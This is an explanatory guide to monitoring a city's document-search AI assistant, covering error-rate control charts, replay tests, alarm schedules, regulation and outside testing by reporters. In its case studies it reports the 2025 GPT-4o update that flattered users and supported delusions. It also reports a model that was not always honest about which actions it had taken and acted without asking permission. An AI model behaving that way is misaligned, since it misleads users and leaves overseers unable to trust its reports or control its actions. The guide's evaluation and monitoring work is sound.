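
Staff can also measure the distance between two months' questions by sorting them into topics:

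distance = ½ × Σ |share this month − share last month|

Suppose 20% of July's questions are about the new benefit, while parking falls from 40% to 30%, libraries from 30% to 25% and other topics from 20% to 15%. Rent assistance stays at 10%. The distance is ½ × (20 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0) = 20%, so a fifth of the questions have moved to a different topic. Staff can get a baseline by splitting one month's questions in half at random and calculating the distance between the halves.

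This distance can rise without any harm. If a summer reading programme brings in questions about library hours that make up an extra 20% of traffic, the distance jumps. But if the assistant gets only 1% of those questions wrong and still gets 6% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate falls to 5%. In an experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), even moving the traffic to a topic missing from every document collection had only a mild effect, with average excess error ranging from −0.4 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the topic.

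The distance can also stay at zero while the answers go wrong. When the council raises the permit fee, residents ask the same questions as before, and the assistant gives them the old fee from an outdated page. The share of questions with no good match doesn't change either, because the outdated page still matches. Staff can use measures of the questions to decide where to add test cases, but they need marked answers to tell whether the assistant is wrong.

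A fixed probe set will not include the new benefit, so staff need to add new questions. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. Staff should report the two scores separately, since adding hard questions to the permanent set would make the assistant appear to get worse.

### Four runs on the same questions

Often several things change at once. Suppose that in June the city switches to a new model and rebuilds its index in the same week, and the error rate rises sharply. To separate the causes, staff replay 2,000 questions from March through all four combinations of old and new model with old and new index. They choose questions whose correct answers have not changed since March. Otherwise the old index would produce false answers wherever the council had changed a rule, and the comparison would reflect those changes as well as the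 quality of the search.

| False answers | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 6% | 10% |
| **New model** | 7% | 14% |

The new model alone adds 1 point (7 − 6) and the new index alone adds 4 (10 − 6). Together they would add 5 points if their effects were independent, giving 11%. The actual rate is 14%, 3 points higher, possibly because the new index returns more passages about the wrong group of residents and the new model repeats them where the old one declined to answer.

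With fewer runs, the result would depend on their order. If staff had tested the new model first and then added the new index, the index would appear to raise the error rate by 7 points (from 7% to 14%). In the opposite order, the index would appear to raise it by only 4 points, and the model by another 4 (from 10% to 14%). The full table also shows that the index is the better change to undo first, because going back to the old index would lower the error rate to 7%, while going back to the old model would lower it only to 10%.

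The combined effect is the hardest to measure because it depends on all four rates. If staff treat the runs as separate samples, the margins of error are about 1.5 points for the model, 1.7 for the index and 2.5 for the combination. The index has clearly made results worse, the combined effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the model's 1-point effect could be due to chance. Using the same questions in every run usually narrows these margins. With 400 questions instead of 2,000, the margin for the combination would be 5.6 points.

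One frozen grader should mark all four runs in the same week, and staff should measure its mistakes separately for each model.

The run with the old model and the old index also tests the replay itself. It should give roughly the error rate that staff found for those questions in March. If it doesn't, the replay software probably differs from the live system. Such differences were the main cause of the largest errors in OpenAI's deployment simulations.

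Staff compare the replay with live traffic to find the effect of new questions. If the error rate is 16% in June's live sample and 14% in the replay of March's questions, the 2-point difference may come from what residents now ask, including questions about rules that have changed.

A "new index" can combine new documents, a new method of splitting them into passages and a new embedding model. Testing every combination of old and new parts would take eight runs for each language model. Staff can save work by starting from the old index and changing one part at a time, but they would miss any effect that appears only when two parts change together.

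### What to save, and what to do when the old model is gone

Besides the usual log, the four runs need the old reranker, a dated copy of the index with its embeddings, and a record of which answers were correct on which dates.

Staff should also save the embedding of each logged query. If the supplier withdraws the old embedding model, staff can no longer search the old index with new questions, but they can still search it with the saved embeddings. Every run must then use the rewritten query from the log, so the replay no longer tests how the new model rewrites questions.

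If the provider has withdrawn the old language model, staff can still get the 6% by marking its saved answers from March. They can get the 7% and the 14% by running the new model on the old and new indexes. They can't get the 10%, because the old model never answered from the new index. They would know that the new index adds 7 points with the new model, but not how much of that increase comes from combining the two.

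During the notice period before a provider withdraws a model, staff should run that model on the newest index and save the answers. They won't be able to run it on an index they rebuild after the withdrawal.

The city can also keep an open model on its own machines as a control. Nobody can withdraw or update it, so if staff keep its settings and software fixed, any lasting change in its answers to the same questions must come from the documents or the search. Its error rate may rise by more or less than the rented model's, because some models are more easily misled by poor passages.

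## Setting alarms, schedules and responses

City staff usually find about 24 false answers in their weekly sample of 400. One week they find 30. They could spend days looking for a cause, but a sample will contain 30 or more false answers about one week in eight even if the error rate stays at 6%. Staff need to decide in advance which results they will act on.

### A limit for one week

In the 1920s the physicist Walter Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone company, devised the control chart for this problem in factories. Staff plot each week's result against a limit that chance alone rarely crosses, usually three standard errors above the normal rate:

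limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.06 + 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94/400) = 0.06 + 3 × 0.0119 = 9.6%

Thirty-nine false answers in a sample of 400 are enough to cross the alarm threshold. If the true rate stays at 6%, this will happen about once in nine years.

A limit that gives so few false alarms is slow to detect a real increase. If the true rate rises to 9%, residents get 600 more false answers a week, but the sample crosses the limit only about one week in three. There is a one in five chance that staff will still have had no alarm after four weeks.

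A limit of two standard errors, or 34 false answers, would catch a rise to 9% in two weeks out of three but cause about three false alarms every two years. To avoid most of these false alarms, staff can mark another 400 answers from the same week whenever a sample reaches 34, and raise the alarm only if the second sample also reaches 34. This catches the rise in 44% of weeks, with less than one false alarm in 20 years. If nothing has changed, they need the second sample only about one week in 37.

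The 6% baseline should come from at least ten weeks of marks, enough to estimate it to within about 0.7 percentage points. Staff should then keep it fixed, because if they recalculate it from recent weeks, a slow rise in errors will raise the limit too.

Staff can also chart the share of all 20,000 answers that the grader flags. A true rise to 9% would lift that share from 9.5% to about 11.8%, far above a three-standard-error limit of 10.1%. But a one-point fall in the grader's specificity would also push the share over that limit, so after an alarm staff should first rerun the grader on its fixed set of marked answers. With a sample this large, ordinary changes in what residents ask may also push the share over the limit, so basing the limit on how much the share varied in past weeks is safer.

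### Adding up small increases

Suppose the error rate rises only to 7.5%. The weekly chart would take about 17 weeks on average to raise an alarm, because it treats each week separately. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the weeks together:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's false answers − 27)

Each week, staff subtract 27 from the number of false answers and add the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. They chose 27 because it is halfway between the 24 false answers they expect at the normal rate of 6% and the 30 they would expect at 7.5%. At 6% the total keeps falling back to zero, but at 7.5% it grows by about three a week. Staff raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

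| Week | False answers in 400 | Difference from 27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | +6 | 7 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 34 | +7 | 14 |
| 5 | 30 | +3 | 17 |
| 6 | 32 | +5 | 22 |

No single week came near 39, but the total crossed 20 in week 6. With these settings, the chart detects a rise to 7.5% in about seven weeks on average and gives a false alarm less than once in ten years. The chart and the weekly limit both take about three weeks to detect a rise to 9%. Staff can plot both charts from the same marks.

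### Twenty measures at once

The city will also want to track faithfulness, completeness, declined answers, recall and the gap between languages. If staff track 20 independent measures and test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Staff would get about 52 false alarms a year and would soon stop investigating them. Testing each measure at 0.25% reduces the weekly chance of any false alarm to about 5%. The three-standard-error limit is close to that level, so staff can use it for all 20 measures and expect about two false alarms a year. Many of the measures are related (an unsupported claim is often also false, for example), so false alarms will tend to cluster in fewer weeks.

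Stricter limits also make real changes harder to detect. The city could reserve alarms for a few measures, such as false answers about rent assistance, and consult the rest only when looking for a cause. Some events justify action without a statistical test, such as a single answer that reveals another resident's personal details.

### What to run, and when

How often to test depends on how much harm a delay would do. A fault that doubles the error rate adds 1,200 false answers a week, or about 170 a day, so cheap automatic tests should run daily even if people can mark answers only once a week. These scheduled tests are meant to catch unannounced changes. Badagi and colleagues recommend that every change to the code, model or prompt should also trigger a set of tests with defined pass marks.

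| When | What the city runs |
|---|---|
| Every answer | Logging, a comparison of fees and deadlines with the official table, and the grader |
| Every day | The 200 probe questions, a count of pages in the index, a dated copy of the index, and the short prompts that detect a changed model |
| Every week | Human marking of 400 random answers, the charts, the grader's fixed set, and counts of complaints and declined answers |
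| Every month | New human marks for the grader, error rates by topic and language, and new probe questions |
| New model | Saved prompts, the 500 benchmark questions, matched pairs, a replay, and new measurements of the grader's mistakes |
| New prompt | Benchmark questions, completeness, declined answers and matched pairs |
| New index or retriever | Recall on the probe set, a list of questions that lost a passage they need, and matched pairs |

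Software can also block an answer before the resident sees it, but it should do so only on the basis of a very precise check. If the city blocked everything its grader flagged, it would withhold 940 correct answers a week to stop 960 false ones. Checking fees against the official table should produce far fewer mistakes.

### Who does what after an alarm

An alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. The city could assign decisions like this.

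| Finding | First response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An answer contradicts the official table | Software withholds it and links to the official page | The manager of the assistant, in advance |
| Errors rise after a new prompt, model or index | Roll back to the previous version | The engineer on duty, without asking permission |
| Answers repeat an outdated page | Remove the page from the index, then correct it | The digital team removes it; the department's editor corrects it |
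| Residents received a wrong deadline | Notify them | The head of the housing department |
| The provider has changed or withdrawn the model | Switch to another tested model, or decline questions on risky topics | The manager of the assistant |

Staff can roll back only if the old version still runs, so they should keep the previous prompt and index ready to use. Notifying residents can be harder, because staff may be able to tell from the log which conversations were affected but not who had them. The city could publish a correction, show it to anyone who reopens an affected conversation, and accept late applications from residents who relied on the wrong date.

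After a repair, staff rerun the questions that failed and continue the weekly marking. One good week is weak evidence that the repair worked, because if the true rate is still 9%, the next sample has a two-in-three chance of falling below the limit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests before the release generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong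 decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings to judge its A/B tests, and the update's training had rewarded the model partly for those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people could therefore do well on the test because of that fault. The city would have the same problem if it tuned its prompt to raise residents' ratings and then used those ratings to check the result.

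Users quickly noticed sycophancy that the tests had missed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

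OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

Consistent with that commitment, OpenAI later cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the model had become worse because it was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

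### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping errors in the software and servers that run the company's models. At their peak, the errors affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From September 4 |
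| Corrupted output | August 25 | Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 | The software could drop the most probable token | September 4 and 12 |

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

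The city's weekly sample would probably have missed the early stage of the misrouting too, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about three answers in a sample of 400. Even if 30% of those answers were false instead of 6%, the sample would contain less than one extra false answer. If 16% of requests were misrouted, it would contain about 15 extra, just enough to reach the limit of 39, but that happened only in the worst hour. The harm was also less evenly spread than these averages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too.

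Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes and developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service and added a test for unexpected characters. A narrow test like that can detect a fault that barely changes the overall error rate. If stray characters normally appear in one answer in 100,000, the city should expect 0.2 cases a week. A fault that raised the rate to one in 1,000 would produce 20 cases a week.

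### Later complaints about coding assistants

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had become worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team had seen no immediate evidence of this in its own use or its main product measures. A week-long investigation found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-answer. The team also tested two months of prompt changes and ruled them out. Staff investigating an alarm should record the causes they rule out, because the remaining cause may be a combination of small faults.

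Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from March and April 2026, in which the product around the model had changed:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26, a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions instead began clearing it at every turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
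- On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The last change most resembles one the city might make, since shortening a prompt or an answer looks harmless. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and removes lines one at a time to measure each one's effect. It also plans to release risky changes gradually.

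In all these cases, complaints helped to reveal faults that the company's tests had missed. The city should therefore chart complaints, even though they cannot give an error rate. If it normally receives 142 thumbs-down ratings a week, a three-standard-error limit is 142 + 3 × √142, or about 178. A count above that would be a reason to mark extra answers that week. Staff should also note providers' announcements on their charts. On October 27, 2026, for example, OpenAI told customers in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a problem, before it had stated a cause.

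### What NIST found

NIST AI 800-4, the US standards institute's March 2026 report on monitoring, contains no limits or schedule for the city to copy. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it asks | Example in the city's assistant |
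|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The weekly share of false answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed searches and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for its users? | Whether residents open the cited pages |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to override its instructions |
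| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Records of consent and deletion |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether one group gets worse answers |

Attendees asked for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. A control limit provides such a threshold. They also described a lack of trusted guidelines, reliable answer keys and ways to share information about incidents. How often to monitor and who should be responsible remained open questions.

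The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but much weaker evidence of how common each problem is, because the attendees were not a random sample and the quotations come from notes, not recordings. It also doesn't test any monitoring method, so a supplier that claims to "follow NIST AI 800-4" has not shown that its alarms work.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the two laws that come closest to requiring tests of this kind. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must collect and review data on how the systems perform in use, and respond to what they find, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains.

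That duty has little practical effect yet because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which the postponed sections define.

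Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that providers could follow to be presumed compliant with the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management. The amendment may make bias tests easier, however, because it extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

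The other law is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an AI tool to assess job applicants has had to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. Facchini notes that the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. The audit compares how often a tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, so it would not measure whether the tool's answers are true. Facchini found that such evidence can expire when a provider changes its model, and recommends a new audit after each change instead of at fixed intervals.

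Most retrieval-based assistants fall outside both laws.

| Assistant | EU monitoring duty | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers residents' questions about permits and benefits | No | No |
| Searches a company's documents for its staff | No | No |
| Assesses whether people qualify for public benefits | Usually, from December 2027 | No |
| Scores job applicants | Usually, from December 2027 | Yes, for jobs in New York City |

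Whether Article 72 requires monitoring depends more on an assistant's purpose than on its technology. A European city could use an assistant to explain the rules for rent assistance without having to monitor it under that article. If the city started using the same assistant to assess applications, the duty would usually apply from December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the disclosure requirement separately from the postponed rules, so both versions would already have to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

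## Testing a live assistant from outside

Suppose a local newspaper wants to know whether the city's assistant gives residents correct answers. Its reporters can't see the log, so they don't know what residents ask, which passages the search found or which model wrote an answer. They can only ask their own questions and check the replies.

### How to run the test

1. Write the questions and record where each one came from, such as readers' letters, popular searches or topics where the assistant seems weak.
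2. Before asking anything, write down the facts that a complete answer needs, with an official source and a date for each.
3. Choose between the app and the programming interface, or API, which lets software send questions straight to a model.
4. Use a new account with memory switched off, start a new conversation for each question, and record the location, the language and whether the account is free or paid.
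5. Repeat every question on several days.
6. Remove the assistants' names, have two people mark each answer, and have a third settle disagreements.
7. Publish the questions, reference answers, full replies and marks.

Reference answers need to include conditions, not just "yes" or "no". When the consumer group Which? asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need.

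Residents use the app, so its answers are the ones that matter. Asking hundreds of questions is much quicker through an API, but the API may lack the app's search, instructions or filters. Companies raised this objection to an August 2026 trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, and it also applies to most of the chatbots in the election study of English and Spanish answers. The reporters could ask 50 questions through both the app and the API, and use the API for the rest only if the results are similar.

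One company's public products can perform differently, so a result for Gemini's chatbot doesn't show how well Google's search summaries perform. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Repeating tests matters because some errors appear only some of the time. If an assistant gives the old permit fee on one day in ten, a single test will miss the error 90% of the time, and a week of daily tests will miss it 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

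The reporters should also keep some questions unpublished. The city could correct the answers to the published questions without fixing the fault that caused the errors, and only new questions on the same topics would show that the fault remained.

### Full Fact's daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's 2026 benchmark, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. People marked the answers against five criteria.

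| Criterion | What the markers looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that fairly represent the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, stated uncertainty, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning where it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without spreading misinformation |

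The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the sensitive civic questions. But Full Fact's markers found that some chatbots presented outdated information as current or did not account for changes to a policy or figure. Such errors could affect people's decisions about their rights and benefits.

Several chatbots also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different rules. ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, compared models' answers with GOV.UK and found a similar fault in one about a grant that is not available in Scotland. The city's assistant makes the same kind of mistake when it gives a 40-year-old the rent assistance deadline for people over 65. To test for it, reporters can ask each question three ways: with no location or age, with one that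 the general rule covers, and with one that is an exception.

The markers also found that the models attributed claims to sources unevenly and, in a handful of cases, were clearly inconsistent. One model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Someone who asked only once might have seen either the good answer or the bad one.

Consistency is a poor measure on its own because an answer should change when editors correct its source page. Full Fact scores factuality and timeliness separately, which helps distinguish such a correction from a new error.

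Ten weeks of daily testing would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but to only 22 different questions. If a chatbot always got 4 of those questions wrong, its error rate on similar questions could be anywhere from 7% to 39%, and testing for more days would not narrow that range. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence of how answers change than of how often people receive wrong ones.

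Full Fact (2026) used a different design in the August trial. Its staff asked models about fake images and false claims both before and after publishing their own fact checks, and several gave misinformation both times. Testers can use this method to see whether a published correction changes an assistant's answers. The newspaper could ask about the permit fee the day before the city corrects its page and every day afterwards.

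### News answers in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real audience searches.

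271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sources, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
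| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Gemini's results look far worse than the others' mainly because of missing and mistaken links to sources, which matter to readers who want to check claims. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so accuracy alone gives little reason to choose between them.

Outdated information was among the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Assistants also altered or invented quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had a significant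 problem with those quotes.

Several features of the design affect the 45% figure. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants had better access than usual. Staff rechecked the significant issues journalists had reported, which would remove false alarms but not find errors the journalists had missed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

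The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and the share of its own answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points if the answers are independent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

The improvement may not be due entirely to better assistants. The broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance, so the second round had fewer about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. But the BBC used business or paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which might have made the second round's answers worse. Neither effect can be measured from the published rates.

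EBU (2025) hoped to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but marking by hand makes that expensive. Testers can keep questions current by writing new ones every day. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions from same-day BBC News reports to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), accuracy differed substantially between world regions, and the chatbots were very fragile when a prompt was imperfect. Fresh questions test whether the search finds today's news, but because they change daily, they are less useful than Full Fact's fixed list for detecting drift.

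### Legal research tools and the vendors' objections

Companies often object that outsiders tested the wrong product or asked unusual questions. Both objections came up in 2024, when Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford used about 200 legal questions to test research tools that search case law and write an answer with citations. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research.

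The first version of the study covered a different Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, because the researchers could not get access to Westlaw's. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was not meant for the kind of questions in the study, and then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. The company also reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which it based on how customers use the tool. Both results could be right, because the researchers deliberately included questions with false premises and lawyers may ask easier ones. Only the company could see what lawyers ask.

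These figures are too old to describe current tools. In October 2025 the testing firm Vals AI reported that three newer legal tools and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% on roughly 200 research questions, while lawyers scored 69%. That test did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools, so it can't show whether they had improved.

### New York City's business chatbot

A test can expose a serious fault without measuring an error rate, because one seriously wrong answer on an official website is enough reason to act. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023, and reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY questioned it about local rules in early 2024. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business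 owners that they could take a share of workers' tips.

Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported days later that the city had left the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then mayor, acknowledged the problems but argued that the chatbot had to be used in the real world to improve. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a new notice telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. That made the chatbot much less useful to the people it was for, who wanted to know what the law required. Readers of the first story then asked it their own questions about work and housing, and THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that it was still encouraging illegal behaviour.

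The chatbot remained in service for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it to save money, and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE later described it as discontinued.

The reporters had found the fault within months of the launch, but they could not withdraw an answer or remove a page. An official auditor can see more than reporters can. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, for example, used the office's own records to examine MyCity, the $100 million project that included the chatbot, and concluded that the city had managed it poorly. That finding concerns contracts and project management, so it does not show how often the chatbot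 was wrong.

### Why headline rates cannot be ranked

Published failure rates for chatbots range from under a third to almost nine in ten. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes how Saturn, a British firm that sells AI to financial advisers, tested chatbots on money questions. *Study* (Cawley, 2026) covers a test by Product.ai that used shopping questions. NewsGuard (2025), a firm that tracks false claims, tests whether chatbots repeat them, and Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers news and voting topics.

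| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | News and politics | A verifiable factual error | About 30% of answers |
| NewsGuard | Built around known false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | 30 popular news questions | A significant issue, including with sources | 45% of answers |
| Saturn, reported by Randall | 121 questions about money | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing or wrong | 57% of answers |
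| Product.ai, reported by Cawley | 220 questions about shopping | A factual conflict, including between assistants | 86%, apparently of questions |

One reply from the city's assistant could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose it correctly tells a resident that a second permit costs $75 and that renewal is online, but links to last year's press release and leaves out the exemption for disabled residents. Under Forum AI's rule, the reply would have no factual error. The EBU and BBC's journalists could mark it down for its source, and Saturn would fail it for the missing exemption. Under Product.ai's rule, the question would count as a conflict if another assistant gave the fee as $60.

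Saturn's 57% failure rate shows how a strict grading rule produces a high rate of failure. The firm ran each question five times on 18 models and failed any answer missing even one required item. If an answer needs eight items and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which is also the average pass rate Saturn reported.

Most of the failures with a reported cause were omissions. A missing figure, limit or deadline caused 18.4% of failures, and other incomplete answers caused 37.1%. Invented rules caused 6.1% and outdated ones 2.3%, or roughly 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. Leaving out a tax deadline, for example, can still be costly, so the strict rule is defensible. But these figures do not show that most answers contain false statements, although "wrong 57% of the time" suggests it. Saturn's choice of questions and rules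 also deserves a close look because its customers compete with chatbots for clients.

The Product.ai figure uses a different unit. Cawley's headline is that assistants are "wrong 86% of the time", but the conflicts counted include product details on which the assistants merely disagreed. The company tested free and paid versions of four assistants. If each of the eight were wrong on 22% of questions, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong on 86% of questions (1 − 0.78⁸), although each would answer 78% of them correctly.

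The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. In Saturn's test, models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest. In the EBU and BBC study, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, as did 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The same assistants could therefore get either rate, depending on which questions the testers chose.

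Changes over time within one series need the same care. NewsGuard's rate almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose less, from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, so a large part of the overall increase came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

A grader's mistakes can also shift the measured error rate. Forum AI uses AI graders that agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. If their sensitivity and specificity for factual errors were both 86%, a flagged share of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a test before the 2024 British election, warns that different ways of marking can give different results.

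Within a test, readers can still compare assistants that answered the same questions under the same rules, if the gap between them is larger than the margin of error. For instance, free models failed Saturn's test 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. To compare two separate tests, someone would have to mark both sets of answers again under one rule, which is possible only if the testers published the answers in full.

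### What outsiders cannot see

A newspaper that asks a city's assistant 100 questions may find that 12 get false answers, but it can't report that the assistant is wrong 12% of the time, because it doesn't know what residents ask. It also can't tell how many people received a wrong permit fee, or whether the error came from the page, the search or the model.

| What outsiders want to know | Access that would supply it |
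|---|---|
| The typical error rate | A random sample of real conversations, without personal details |
| The cause of a false answer | The rewritten query, passages, prompt and model version for that answer |
| Which users are affected | Error rates by topic and language, with the number of answers behind each |
| Why answers changed | Dates of changes to the model, prompt, index and pages |
| How many people saw an error | A count of similar questions in the log |

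The data needed to find the cause is the least sensitive. The reporters wrote their own test questions, so the city could give them the log entries for those conversations without revealing anything about residents. The city might withhold the standing instructions for security reasons, but it could release the retrieved passages, which came from public pages. With those passages, the reporters could check whether the answers were faithful to them as well as true. Citations are a weaker substitute, because the model may have received pages that it did not cite.

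The error rate is harder to supply because real conversations contain private details. The city could keep the conversations private by letting an outside auditor draw the sample and watch staff mark it, or by running the auditor's grader on its own computers and releasing only the counts. The auditor would need to choose the sample and control the marking rules, since a city that picked its own 400 answers could leave out the worst ones.

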